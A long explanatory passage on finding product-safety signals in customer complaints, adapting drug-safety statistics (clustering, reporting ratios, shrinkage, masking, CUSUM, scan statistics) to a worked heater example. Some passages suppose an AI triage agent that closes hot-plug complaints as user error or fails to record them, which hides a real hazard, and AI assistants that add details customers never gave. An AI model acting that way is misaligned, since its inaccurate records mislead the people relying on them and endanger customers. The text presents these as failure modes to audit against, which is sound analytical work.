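Counting reports by code finds only the problems that someone has anticipated. Several safety concerns about HPV vaccines involved conditions with overlapping symptoms, including chronic fatigue syndrome and postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS), in which the heart races when a person stands up. A search for those diagnoses would miss patients who had the symptoms but no diagnosis.

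*Current Safety Concerns with Human Papillomavirus Vaccine* (2017) describes a search of VigiBase for reports relevant to safety concerns about the vaccine. The researchers used a statistical method to group reports with similar combinations of symptoms, and obtained 54 clusters of at least five reports. The four largest contained 71% of the reports and described side effects already on the label. Four smaller clusters, totalling 694 cases, were relevant to the safety concerns. Reports in these clusters often combined headache and dizziness with fatigue or fainting, and only a minority gave a diagnosis that would explain the symptoms.

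That method relied on symptoms that people had already coded. Language models can also group reports by the customer's own words:

1. Description. A model writes a short description of the problem in each report, leaving out names and supposed causes.
2. Embedding. Another model converts each description into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers, so "plug scorching" ends up close to "couldn't hold the bit that goes in the wall".
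3. Clustering. An algorithm groups embeddings that are close together.
4. Summary. A model reads reports from each cluster and writes a title and a summary.
5. Human review. A person reads original reports from inside the cluster and from just outside it, then decides whether they describe a distinct problem.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes an early system of this kind, which Anthropic built so that staff could study how people used its Claude models without reading their conversations. The system revealed a network of accounts that were generating spam to manipulate search engines. The pattern across accounts broke Anthropic's rules, although no single conversation did.

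Applied to all 100,000 complaints, this method might produce a cluster of about 520 complaints about hot plugs, 20 of them from the heater. The retailer would still have to break the cluster down by product, because its overall size would not show that the heater was unusual. Cluster boundaries may also change from one run to the next, so the retailer should not use cluster membership as the count. Instead, the reviewer should turn the cluster into a question, such as "Did the customer describe a plug or socket as hot, discoloured or melted?" The retailer can then have a model answer it for every complaint about every product and use the answers for statistical testing.

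Repeated clustering can show how stable the groups are. In *Consensus clustering for case series identification and adverse event profiles in pharmacovigilance*, Norén, Meldau and Chandler (2021) ran many cluster analyses and grouped reports that repeatedly ended up together. In tests on reports about three drugs, the results scored between 0.80 and 0.92 on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The groups also made clinical sense, since 86% to 94% of the time reviewers could pick out a report that did not belong. The retailer could repeat its own clustering and give less weight to groups that keep changing.

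Even a stable cluster may not have a common cause. Ward and colleagues found four clusters in the Danish HPV reports. In one, people had submitted 95% of the 130 reports after the start of 2015, the year a television documentary about suspected side effects drew heavy media coverage. They consider media coverage the likely stimulus for that cluster. Across all four clusters, the authorities received 64 serious reports in a single week that December, the month after the European Medicines Agency had concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link between the vaccines and POTS or chronic fatigue syndrome. The reports in the 130-report cluster were similar, but they were poor evidence that the vaccine had caused the symptoms.

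Summaries can also lose rare details. If three of the 20 customers mention a click before the plug heats up, a summary of the cluster may leave out the click, even though it might identify the faulty part. The model should list unusual details with links to the reports that contain them, and someone should regularly read a sample of the reports that fit no cluster.

### One agent or a separate reader

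The retailer could have its triage agent look for patterns as it answers complaints, or have a separate system look for them across all complaints. If the triage agent can see that three other customers have reported hot plugs, it can ask about the socket while the customer is still there. But it also has to satisfy the customer and perhaps meet a target for closing complaints. Past cases can also distract it, as they did GPT-5 when Ng and colleagues gave it both sample cases and written procedures.

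A separate reader can work slowly, cover every complaint and start again when a new question arises. It cannot talk to customers, so it makes sense to let it send questions back to the triage agent. If it notices a possible group of reports about hot plugs, it could have the agent spend the next month asking every heater owner whether the plug gets hot and what it is plugged into. The agent should ask owners of other models too, because asking only about the suspect model would inflate its count.

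Separating the two jobs does not make their errors independent. A reader that sees only the triage agent's notes will miss whatever the agent left out, so it needs the original messages. Even then, it may share the agent's assumption that warm heater plugs are normal. A keyword search for "hot", "burn" or "melt" near "plug" is a useful extra check because it doesn't depend on a judgment about what is normal for a heater, though it will return many irrelevant complaints.

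### Machine-written reports

Customers can now have an AI assistant write their complaints, which makes the complaints harder to count and group. One person can send dozens of differently worded complaints about the same heater, and a text comparison may not flag them as duplicates. Twenty genuine customers who use the same assistant may send almost identical messages, which a duplicate detector might merge or a spam filter might discard. An assistant may also add plausible details that the customer never mentioned.

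Wording is therefore a poor guide to how many people have a problem. The retailer should count distinct heaters, using order or serial numbers, and count unverified complaints separately rather than ignore them, because someone who received the heater as a present may have no order number. Asking for a photo of the plug and the rating label would help verify a complaint, although people can fake photos too. Automatic alerts need similar treatment, since one broken sensor can send thousands of alerts about a single fault.

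### Privacy and retention

Removing personal details protects the people who report, but it makes duplicates harder to find. Barrett and colleagues point out that even a human expert cannot recognise some pairs of reports in VigiBase that national authorities have confirmed as duplicates, because the shared versions contain too little information. The retailer can reduce this problem by replacing each customer's identity with a code and keeping the key in a separate system that few people can access.

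Privacy rules can also hide small groups. Clio drops clusters that involve too few people, because a description of a small group might identify someone. *Urania* (2025), by Liu, Cohen and colleagues, describes a similar system with a mathematical limit on how much any one user's data can affect the results. Such a limit necessarily makes it hard to see a small group, such as 20 reports of hot plugs among 100,000 complaints. These protections suit a company that wants to publish general trends, but a retailer trying to find a dangerous heater needs a few authorised people who can read the original complaints.

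Limits on how long data can be kept are a problem when faults take years to emerge. In the General Motors case, more than 10 years passed between an early complaint and the recall. Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, a manufacturer may keep the personal data in its complaints register for no more than five years. The retailer can comply with such a limit by deleting names, addresses and order numbers while keeping the model, batch, dates and a description of the fault with identifying details removed. It should finish looking for duplicates before it deletes anything, because afterwards it may be unable to tell whether two complaints came from the same customer.

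## Testing whether one problem is reported too often

Once the retailer has coded its complaints and linked any duplicates, it can test whether 20 hot-plug complaints are too many for one heater model. The usual method in drug safety, *disproportionality analysis*, compares the mix of problems in one product's reports with the mix in reports about all other products. Unlike the earlier calculation of the odds of a defect, it doesn't require guesses about how common defects are or how much a defect would raise the share of hot-plug complaints.

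Drug safety centres adopted these methods because they had more reports than people could review. The World Health Organization's database received over 2.7 million new reports in 2019, according to *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*.

### The two-by-two table

The calculation starts from four counts, which specialists label a to d.

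| | Hot plug | Other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater | 20 (a) | 980 (b) | 1,000 |
| Other products | 500 (c) | 98,500 (d) | 99,000 |

Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, set out the usual ways of summarising such a table. The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) is the share of the heater's complaints that mention a hot plug, divided by the same share for other products:

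PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 2% ÷ 0.505% = 3.96

The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) compares hot-plug complaints with complaints about other problems, rather than with all complaints:

ROR = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = 4.02

The two ratios are close whenever the problem is rare.

The *information component* (IC) compares the heater's count of 20 with an expected count. Hot plugs come up in 520 of the 100,000 complaints, so 1,000 complaints about an average product would include 5.2 about hot plugs. The IC is the base-2 logarithm of the observed count divided by the expected count, here log₂(20 ÷ 5.2), or 1.94. An IC of 0 means the two counts are equal, and each increase of 1 means the ratio of observed to expected doubles.

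A ratio of 4 could still be luck. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the table departs from what chance would typically produce. With N for the total number of complaints, the formula in *Early postmarketing reporting patterns of resmetirom in FAERS* is:

χ² = N(ad − bc)² ÷ [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)] ≈ 43

If hot plugs were equally common in complaints about every product, there would be less than a 5% chance of chi-squared reaching 4. Some analysts apply Yates's correction, which makes the test more conservative and lowers the heater's chi-squared to about 40.

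### When to call it a signal

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) set out the best-known rule in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*. They developed the PRR on the UK's database of suspected drug reactions and required at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared of at least 4, all of which the heater easily meets.

Other rules use the lower limit of a 95% confidence interval, which is a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. The interval for the heater's ROR is 2.6 to 6.3. The EMA, the EU's medicines regulator, lists a validation study that counted a signal when the lower limit of the PRR's interval was above 1 and there were at least three reports. For the IC, the lower limit must be above 0.

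The retailer's choice of measure doesn't matter much. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* reports that PROTECT, a European research consortium, found that organisations could choose whichever measure is easiest to run and interpret. The threshold matters more, since a lower one finds problems earlier but produces more flags. A retailer with 2,000 products and 50 problem codes would run 100,000 tests, and some products would cross the threshold by chance.

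### Small counts

Suppose one model of lamp draws 20 complaints in the quarter, and one of them mentions a hot plug. That single complaint gives the lamp a PRR of 9.6, more than twice the heater's. If the retailer sells 1,000 products with about 20 complaints each, roughly 100 of them will have at least one hot-plug complaint by chance. A list ranked by PRR would put all of those products above the heater.

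*Bayesian shrinkage* deals with this by pulling ratios based on little evidence towards 1. It starts from the assumption that a product is ordinary and lets the reports gradually outweigh it. *Pharmacovigilance of triazole antifungal agents* uses a simple version, which adds half a report to both the observed and the expected count:

IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)]

The lamp's expected count is about 0.1, so the extra halves turn a ratio of nearly 10 into one of about 2.5. The heater's ratio only drops from 3.8 to 3.6. The formula for the lower limit, which also appears in *Signals of interstitial lung disease with novel antineoplastic agents in ovarian cancer*, widens the gap further by subtracting more when there are few reports:

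IC lower limit = IC − 3.3 × (observed + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2 × (observed + 0.5)^(−3/2)

| | Observed | Expected | PRR | Shrunken IC | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater | 20 | 5.2 | 3.96 | 1.85 | 1.10 |
| Lamp | 1 | 0.1 | 9.6 | 1.31 | −2.47 |

The heater now scores well above the lamp, and only the heater counts as a signal. The three-case minimum in Evans and colleagues' rule would also have excluded the lamp, but shrinkage works gradually and produces a usable ranking. Hammad, Naylor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* that a few additional reports can greatly inflate an ROR based on a small sample.

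### What an agent's closures do to the test

Suppose the triage agent decides that 14 of the 20 heater owners caused the problem themselves, perhaps by using an extension lead. It closes their complaints as user error, and the retailer leaves those complaints out of its counts. The heater's count of hot-plug complaints falls from 20 to six, while the count for the other products stays at 500.

Suppose instead that the agent fails to record 70% of hot plugs, whatever the product. The heater again has six recorded hot plugs, but the other products have only 150.

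| | Everything counted | 14 heater complaints left out | 70% lost for every product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater's hot plugs | 20 | 6 | 6 |
| Other products' hot plugs | 500 | 500 | 150 |
| PRR | 3.96 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| ROR (95% interval) | 4.0 (2.6 to 6.3) | 1.2 (0.5 to 2.7) | 4.0 (1.8 to 9.1) |
| Chi-squared | 43 | 0.2 | 13 |
| IC lower limit | 1.10 | −1.17 | 0.25 |
| Meets the 2001 rule | Yes | No | Yes |

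Every rule here would still catch the signal after an agent loses 364 hot-plug complaints, but the agent that drops 14 makes the heater look ordinary. Dropping 11 would have been enough to bring the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) below 2.

van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues (2002), in *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems*, worked out why some losses matter so much more than others. In a simplified version of their argument, the retailer keeps a fraction p of all complaints about the heater and a fraction q of all complaints about hot plugs. The four recorded counts are then:

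- heater, hot plug: a × p × q
- heater, other problems: b × p
- other products, hot plug: c × q
- other products, other problems: d

In the ROR, p and q each appear once above the line and once below, so they cancel:

ROR = (a × p × q × d) ÷ (b × p × c × q) = ad ÷ bc

A company can therefore lose half its heater complaints and most of its hot-plug complaints without biasing the ratio. The ratio is biased only if losses depend on the combination of this product and this problem. If, after any general losses, the retailer keeps only a fraction r of the hot-plug complaints about the heater, the ROR is multiplied by r. Here r is 0.3, so the ROR falls from 4.02 to 1.2.

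Van der Heijden and colleagues give hair loss as an example of such a loss. Patients on chemotherapy often lose their hair, but they and their doctors accept it as part of treatment and rarely report it. The antifungal drug terbinafine seldom causes hair loss, but people usually take it for a cosmetic nail problem, and the Dutch monitoring centre receives relatively many reports. An agent that regards warm plugs as normal for heaters would make the same kind of allowance as the chemotherapy patients.

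If 90% of complaints were lost evenly, the heater would have only two hot-plug complaints left, too few for the rule. The retailer could make up for that by waiting for more complaints. Waiting doesn't help with the 14 closures, because the agent will keep dismissing heater complaints at the same rate and the ratio will stay near 1.2.

Counting symptoms regardless of why complaints were closed prevents closures from hiding a warning signal. An auditor can check for hidden signals by running the test twice, with and without complaints closed as user error. If including those complaints raises a product's ratio from 1.2 to 3.96, someone should read them.

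### One product hiding another

The heater's ratio also depends on complaints about other products. If a badly designed hair dryer gets 2,000 hot-plug complaints in the same quarter, hot plugs will make up 2.5% of complaints about products other than the heater. The heater's 2% then gives a PRR of 0.8, which makes it appear slightly safer than average. Specialists call this *masking*. About 500 hot-plug complaints about the hair dryer would bring the heater's PRR down to 2.

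Maignen, Hauben and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses*, looked for masking in almost 50,000 combinations of drug and event in two databases, the EU's EudraVigilance and one belonging to the drug company Pfizer. Other products masked about 60% of combinations to some degree in EudraVigilance and 84% in Pfizer's database. Masking they considered important was very rare, at 0.003% of combinations, and mainly affected events with few reports. Even so, removing the product with the largest masking effect revealed 974 new statistical signals in EudraVigilance, some of them true. Most had presumably been just short of the threshold.

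Masking can be severe for individual events. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* examined reports to the US Food and Drug Administration of osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue. As a check, the study included 34 drugs that should have had no connection with the condition, so their reporting odds ratios (RORs) should have been around 1. All were below 1, with a median of 0.16. A drug with the median ROR would need about six times its share of osteonecrosis reports to reach 1.

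Much of the effect came from bone-loss drugs and from HIV drugs that had been the subject of lawsuits. Together they accounted for 58% of osteonecrosis cases. Excluding every report that named them as suspect drugs raised the median to 0.38, and excluding steroids as well raised it to 0.44. Removing the drugs most responsible for the effect helps, but it may not restore a fair baseline.

A retailer's database is smaller and less varied than either regulator's, and one bad product could easily dominate a problem code. The higher figure for Pfizer's database is consistent with that. For each problem, the retailer can rerun the test without the product that has the most complaints.

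### Choosing what to compare with

Comparing the heater only with other heaters would answer the objection that all heater plugs run warm. If 1% of complaints about other heaters mention hot plugs, the PRR is 2, which is less striking but still worth having an engineer investigate.

A narrow comparison can remove a false signal. Early analyses linked SGLT2 inhibitors, a group of diabetes drugs, to acute kidney injury. Hammad and colleagues report that the signal disappeared when researchers compared the drugs with other treatments for similar patients, and later studies suggested that the drugs might protect the kidneys.

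Comparing a product only with similar products can also hide a true warning signal. Cutroneo and colleagues note that a cancer drug that harms the heart might look normal beside other cancer drugs, since many of them also harm the heart. Similarly, if a supplier sold the same faulty plug to every heater maker, comparing heaters with each other would not reveal the fault. Cutroneo and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the whole database and using narrower comparisons as a check.

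Splitting the heater's complaints into subgroups can make a signal clearer. If 15 of the 20 hot plugs came from one factory batch with 100 complaints, that batch would have a PRR of about 30. PROTECT found that testing subgroups by age and country worked better than stratification, which adjusts for such differences within one overall figure. Hammad and colleagues are warier of subgroups, because small groups give unstable ratios. Splitting 1,000 complaints into 50 batches would produce many results like the lamp's.

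### Why a high ratio does not establish a cause

In reports to the Dutch monitoring centre, van der Heijden and colleagues found that signs of heart failure, such as swollen legs, were more common with diuretics than with other drugs (ROR 1.58, interval 1.21 to 2.05). But doctors prescribe diuretics for heart failure, so many of these patients may have had the symptoms before taking the drug. Similarly, people may buy a powerful heater because their home is old and cold, and old homes have worn sockets.

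Splitting the table can help test an explanation like this. In the same data, the ROR for diuretics was 1.29 among patients who were not taking anti-inflammatory painkillers and 3.04 among those who were, which suggested that the two drugs might interact. The retailer could make separate tables for customers who used an extension lead and those who didn't. If the heater's ratio is about 4 in both, leads do not explain the excess. If it is high only with leads, the combination may be the problem, and the heater may still need a redesign or a better warning. The agent has to record lead use for every product before anyone can make these tables.

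Publicity is another possible cause. Suppose a heater has nothing wrong with it and would normally draw five hot-plug complaints. A news item about heater fires then prompts another 15 owners to check their plugs and complain that they are hot. The heater now has 20 complaints and a PRR of about 4, the same as for a defective heater. Publicity can also increase reports about similar products. Cutroneo and colleagues report that after the cholesterol drug cerivastatin was withdrawn, reports of muscle breakdown rose for other statins as well. They suggest comparing the ratio before and after the publicity began.

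Drug safety databases also don't record how many people took a drug, and most reactions go unreported. Van der Heijden and colleagues cite comparisons in which as few as one reaction in 70 was reported. A PRR of 4 therefore doesn't mean that the heater is four times as likely to have a hot plug. If the heater also had a bad thermostat that brought in 4,000 more complaints, the plugs would be just as hot, but hot plugs would fall to 0.4% of its complaints and the PRR to 0.8.

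The retailer is better placed than a drug regulator because it knows how many heaters it has sold. It can calculate hot-plug complaints per 10,000 heaters, compare that rate with other models, and catch the model with the bad thermostat. This rate understates how common hot plugs are, since many owners won't complain, but it doesn't depend on how many other problems the product has.

Published studies often overlook these limits. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 100 disproportionality studies, many of which exaggerated the evidence for a causal link or used the ratios to compare the safety of drugs. Hammad and colleagues describe a false alarm in which an early analysis found disproportionately many reports of the nerve disease ALS among people taking statins. An FDA investigation and later population studies found no increased risk.

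A low ratio is no safer to rely on than a high one, because masking and differential loss can lower it. Before the General Motors recall, the regulator compared air bag complaints across car models and was reassured by a ratio near 1.

### How well the tests find known risks

Evans and colleagues tried their rule on the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports in the UK. It produced 481 signals for 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were known reactions, 13% were probably effects of the patient's illness, and 17% (about 80 signals, or five or six per drug) needed further evaluation. This is good evidence that the rule detects real reactions, but it doesn't show how many known reactions the rule missed. Drugs with fewer reports would be a harder test.

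Later comparisons found that none of the standard measures was clearly best. Hammad and colleagues describe a study that tested several of them on databases belonging to regulators and companies. Performance varied widely between databases, and settings that found more true reactions usually raised more false alarms. The share of signals that were false alarms also grew the longer a drug had been on the market. The retailer could therefore start with a published threshold, but would have to test it on its own past complaints.

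Machine learning may do better than disproportionality analysis. *Comparative Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Methods*, a systematic review that Duru, Ezeja and colleagues presented in May 2026, includes 12 studies that compared the two on reports of drug reactions. Machine learning performed better in nine of them.

| | Machine learning | Disproportionality analysis |
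|---|---|---|
| Known reactions found (range across studies) | 43% to 100% | 18% to 75% |
| AUROC (range across studies) | 0.52 to 1.0 | 0.46 to 0.69 |
| AUROC in the study with the best gradient boosting result | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Adverse events found in the first year, out of five | 4 | 0 |

AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a true reaction above a false one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, produced the results in the last two rows.

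By these figures the simple ratios look poor, and in some databases they could barely tell true reactions from false ones. But Duru and colleagues note that machine learning did better when it had information besides the disproportionality figures, so some of its advantage may come from the extra data, which an expert reviewing a flagged ratio would also look at. Two studies found that Bayesian methods or propensity scores (a way of adjusting for differences between patients) did as well or better.

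Machine learning methods also need confirmed examples to learn from. Drug safety researchers have long lists of established reactions, while a retailer might have a dozen past recalls. The retailer would probably do best to start with the ratios, which an auditor can check with a calculator, and add machine learning if it improves results on the retailer's own data.

Neither approach can count complaints that the agent has removed. *Rethinking drug safety signal detection and causality assessment* (Chhikara and Hammad, 2025) argues that AI tools may overlook real risks or flag false ones when information is missing unevenly. It is an opinion article and does not test this claim. In the heater example, a model trained on records missing 14 of the 20 hot-plug complaints would learn that this heater is normal.

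### Risks that one good report can reveal

Many drug safety specialists would object to starting with counts. A single case of a reaction like Stevens-Johnson syndrome can be enough evidence to act, so waiting for a ratio to cross a threshold would only cause delay.

The history of drug withdrawals offers some support. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) identified the best evidence available before each withdrawal between 1953 and 2013. For 330 of the 462 products (71%), that evidence was case reports. Clinical trials and systematic reviews together accounted for about 7%.

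The share based on case reports has fallen, from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 64% for those launched in the 1990s and 35% for those launched between 2000 and 2008, though the last figure covers only 26 products. The study also doesn't distinguish a reader who spotted something in two or three cases from a regulator who noticed that cases were piling up. It shows that regulators have often acted without formal studies, but this doesn't establish that expert reading works better than counting. Regulators also weren't always quick, since the median time from the first report of a reaction to the first withdrawal was six years.

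Shrinkage is a stronger reason to have experts read reports. With the formula above, the lower limit of the IC cannot rise above 0 on one or two reports, however extraordinary they are. The rule from Evans and colleagues also misses them because it requires three. If a customer sends a photo of a heater plug that melted in a new wall socket, with a fire officer's report, no test in this section will flag it, even though an engineer would want to see it that day.

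Cutroneo and colleagues see counting as a first pass. Once a combination has passed the threshold, someone has to read the reports to check whether they are of good enough quality, have features in common and plausibly point to the product as the cause. The narrative is essential because it may be the only place where the reporter describes the order of events.

A single complaint about a plug that is hot but undamaged is as ambiguous to an expert as to the agent. The retailer should send reports of melted plugs, fires and electric shocks straight to an engineer, and count the milder complaints until there are enough to be worth reading together.

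## Watching report counts over time and place

A retailer that compares its products once a quarter may sell a dangerous heater for months before the first comparison. It can raise an alarm sooner if it counts hot-plug complaints every week and compares each count with the heater's earlier ones. Health departments have long tracked visits and phone calls in the same way to spot outbreaks before laboratories confirm them.

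### From visits and calls to daily counts

England's syndromic surveillance began in 1999 as a pilot in one region, based on faxed weekly counts of "cold or flu" calls to a health helpline. Elliot, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *From Fax to Secure File Transfer Protocol*, describe what it has become. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) now runs six national systems, which cover family doctors, emergency departments, and telephone and online advice. Each working day it goes through four steps:

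1. Counting. The agency sorts over 200,000 daily patient encounters into more than 140 indicators, such as cough or diarrhoea, and adds them up by day.
2. Baseline. Software estimates how many to expect, allowing for weekdays, public holidays and changes in how much data each provider sends.
3. Alarm. The software flags counts that are too far above the estimate. *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* describes an earlier stage, when it tested over 12,000 series a day. A "historical" alarm meant that activity was unusual for the time of year, and a "spike" alarm meant that it had recently risen.
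4. Investigation. Staff assess the risk behind more than 50 flagged counts a day and decide whether to alert anyone. They follow a standard procedure that dates from the London 2012 Olympics.

A count that stays normal is also useful. In 2005, an oil depot north of London exploded and sent smoke over south-east England. Officials used counts of calls and doctors' consultations about breathing problems to check whether people were falling ill, and found the results reassuring.

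England's doctors enter standard codes, but many American hospitals send free text. In New York City, the "chief complaint" field holds the patient's own description of the illness. *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues, 2005) describes a program that searches this field for strings of characters that indicate a syndrome. This method is cruder than a language model. A similar search of customer reports for "hot" and "plug" would also count a customer who writes that the plug isn't hot. But a string search applies the same rule every day, so its mistakes are less likely than a language model's to change from one month to the next.

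Some contacts are left out of the count because of how they are coded. *Telephone Triage Service Data for Detection of Influenza-Like Illness* describes an American nurse helpline that sent daily totals to a surveillance programme. The nurses coded requests for health information separately from calls seeking advice about a current illness, and the programme never received the information calls. A triage agent that files "Is it normal for the plug to get hot?" as a request for information would leave the complaint out of the count in the same way.

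### The cumulative sum

At the baseline rate, the heater draws 5.2 hot-plug complaints a quarter, or 0.4 a week. A defect that raises this to 20 a quarter adds only about one a week, so no single week need look alarming. The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, carries the excess forward from one week to the next:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + count − k)

S(t) is the sum in week t, and it starts at 0. Each week the retailer adds the new count and subtracts an allowance, k. If the result is negative, it resets the sum to 0, so that a quiet year can't build up credit that would hide a later fault. The alarm goes off when the sum exceeds a threshold, h. With k = 0.8 and h = 4, seven weeks might look like this:

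| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-plug complaints | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.4 |

The sum passes 4 in week seven. A rule that required four complaints in one week would have stayed silent throughout.

The comparison is fair because the two rules produce false alarms about equally often. If complaints about a heater with no defect arrive at random at 0.4 a week, either rule will raise a false alarm about once every 24 or 25 years. At the defective heater's rate of about 1.5 complaints a week, the cumulative sum takes around six weeks on average to raise an alarm, and the four-in-a-week rule takes 14.

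The allowance comes from the size of the rise that the retailer most wants to catch. Knoth, in *pois.cusum.crit.L0L1*, a manual page for statistical software, gives the formula for counts like these. To detect a rise from 0.4 to 1.4 a week:

k = (1.4 − 0.4) ÷ (ln 1.4 − ln 0.4) ≈ 0.8

With this value of k, the cumulative sum is a running version of the earlier likelihood ratio calculation for the quarter's complaints. Each increase of 1 in the sum multiplies the likelihood ratio by 3.5, so a sum of 4.4 means that the recent complaints are about 250 times as likely under a rate of 1.4 a week as under a rate of 0.4.

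### Setting the threshold

The threshold of 4 is only an illustration. To choose a real one, the retailer should start with the number of false alarms its staff can investigate. Suppose it watches 100,000 combinations of product and problem, each with a baseline like the heater's. If each one gives a false alarm every 24 years, the retailer will have about 80 false alarms a week. To have only one a week, each combination would have to give a false alarm only once every 100,000 weeks.

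The *in-control average run length* is the average time between false alarms. Software can calculate it for any k and h, or the retailer can simulate years of fault-free complaints and try different thresholds. In Knoth's example, the baseline is 0.52 per period. The user will accept one false alarm in 500 periods and wants to detect a fault within seven periods on average. The software returns a k of about 0.95 and an h of about 3.83.

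For the heater, raising the threshold h by 1 cuts the rate of false alarms by a factor of about 3.5 and delays detection by about a week and a half. To get only one false alarm a week across its whole range, the retailer would therefore need a threshold of about 7.5, and it would wait about 11 weeks for the heater's alarm instead of six. It could keep the lower threshold for products that can start fires and use a higher one for the rest.

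These figures assume that complaints arrive independently. If they come in bursts, perhaps after a news story, false alarms will be more frequent. Replaying a few past years of complaints would give a more realistic false-alarm rate.

### The deaths of Harold Shipman's patients

Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered more than 200 of his patients before his arrest in 1998. In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (2003), Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues used deaths between 1979 and 1997 among Shipman's patients aged 65 and over to examine when statistical monitoring could have raised an alarm.

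The method is closely related to the cumulative sum. It compares the number of deaths among a doctor's patients in each period with the number expected for patients at similar risk, and adds up the evidence that the death rate is too high. An alarm goes off when the total crosses a boundary, which the analyst sets by weighing the chance of accusing a normal doctor against the chance of missing one whose patients die at, say, twice the expected rate.

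The same method applied to the same doctor could have raised an alarm in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the source of the data and on whom the researchers compared him with. An alarm in 1985 would have come 13 years before his arrest and before most of his victims died, while one in 1997 would have made little difference.

In the same paper, Spiegelhalter and colleagues examined heart surgery on babies at Bristol Royal Infirmary. An alarm was possible there after the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register was published, which presumably supplied the national figures for comparison.

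Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, stress that Shipman was detectable in 1985 "only theoretically", because nobody had data on death rates for individual family doctors. A later study for the public inquiry found usable data from 1993 onwards and monitored 1,009 doctors up to 1999. Shipman and 11 others crossed the threshold. The others probably did so because many of their patients died in care homes. At that rate, monitoring all 27,000 or so family doctors in England and Wales would have flagged nearly 300 innocent ones over the same period. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend using the method for screening, followed by a cautious investigation in several stages.

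The analysis counted deaths whatever cause Shipman had given for them, and designers of triage agents should copy this approach. A count of only the deaths he had recorded as suspicious would have found nothing. The retailer's count will be just as useless if it includes only the hot plugs that its agent considers worrying.

### Seasons and trends

A fixed baseline of 0.4 a week is too simple for a heater, because people use heaters in winter. If a heater with no defect drew one hot-plug complaint a week in January, the sum would rise by 0.2 in an average week and could eventually trigger an alarm.

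A short recent baseline creates a different problem because it soon includes any outbreak under way. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle, 2014) demonstrates a method that compares each week with the previous seven. The method caught a German salmonella outbreak in 2011, but those cases then raised the alarm threshold so far that it would have missed a smaller outbreak just afterwards. Likewise, if a heater slowly gets worse, early complaints could raise the baseline enough to make later ones look normal.

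The Farrington method, which many European public health institutes use, deals with both problems. In the version that UKHSA runs every week, the software fits a regression to five years of weekly counts, with a long-term trend and a seasonal pattern. It gives less weight to past weeks with unusually high counts, so that old outbreaks don't inflate the baseline. Salmon and colleagues also recommend leaving out the most recent 26 weeks, in case an outbreak has already begun. The software then predicts this week's count and sets a threshold that chance alone would rarely exceed. Simms, Charlett and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system*, give the score that UKHSA uses:

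score = (count − expected) ÷ (threshold − expected)

A score of 1 or more raises an alarm. For the heater, with 0.4 complaints expected, the threshold would be about 3 complaints, so a week with two complaints scores about 0.6. None of the seven weeks above would have raised an alarm, because the method scores each week separately.

The Farrington method is therefore better for large, seasonal counts that may jump suddenly, such as the 40 or so hot-plug complaints the retailer receives each week across all its products. It also needs little tuning for each series. The cumulative sum is better for a small, persistent rise. Salmon and colleagues describe a way to combine them, using a regression to predict each week's count and a cumulative sum to add up the excess over the prediction. A heater launched this autumn has no five-year history, so the retailer would have to borrow the seasonal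 pattern from older heaters.

### Clusters in one place

If a fault affects only one area, the extra reports may be hard to see in a national count. The retailer could test each town separately, but that would produce many more false alarms. A *scan statistic* searches all the areas and periods together and adjusts for how many it searches.

The version that Kulldorff and colleagues developed for New York needs only the date and place of each case. Suppose four of the heater's 20 hot-plug complaints came from Leeds, and four of the 20 arrived in the last fortnight. If place and time were unrelated, we would expect about 4 × 4 ÷ 20 = 0.8 complaints from Leeds in that fortnight. If there were three, Leeds might have a local problem.

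The chance of getting three or more there is only about 1.3%, but a search through thousands of areas and periods will always turn up something that looks unlikely. The software therefore shuffles the dates among the complaints, repeats the whole search and records the strongest cluster. It does this 999 times to estimate how often chance produces a cluster as strong as the one in the real data.

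Kulldorff and colleagues tried the method on a year of emergency visits for diarrhoea, using circles up to 5 km in radius and periods of up to a week. The strongest signal based on patients' home addresses covered 17 postcode areas, where 63 residents had made emergency visits in two days, against 34.7 expected. A citywide rise in diarrhoea began the next day, and laboratory tests pointed to rotavirus. Three of the four strongest signals in the study came just before citywide outbreaks. The fourth was a group of ten patients at one hospital in Queens, which the researchers couldn't link to any known outbreak.

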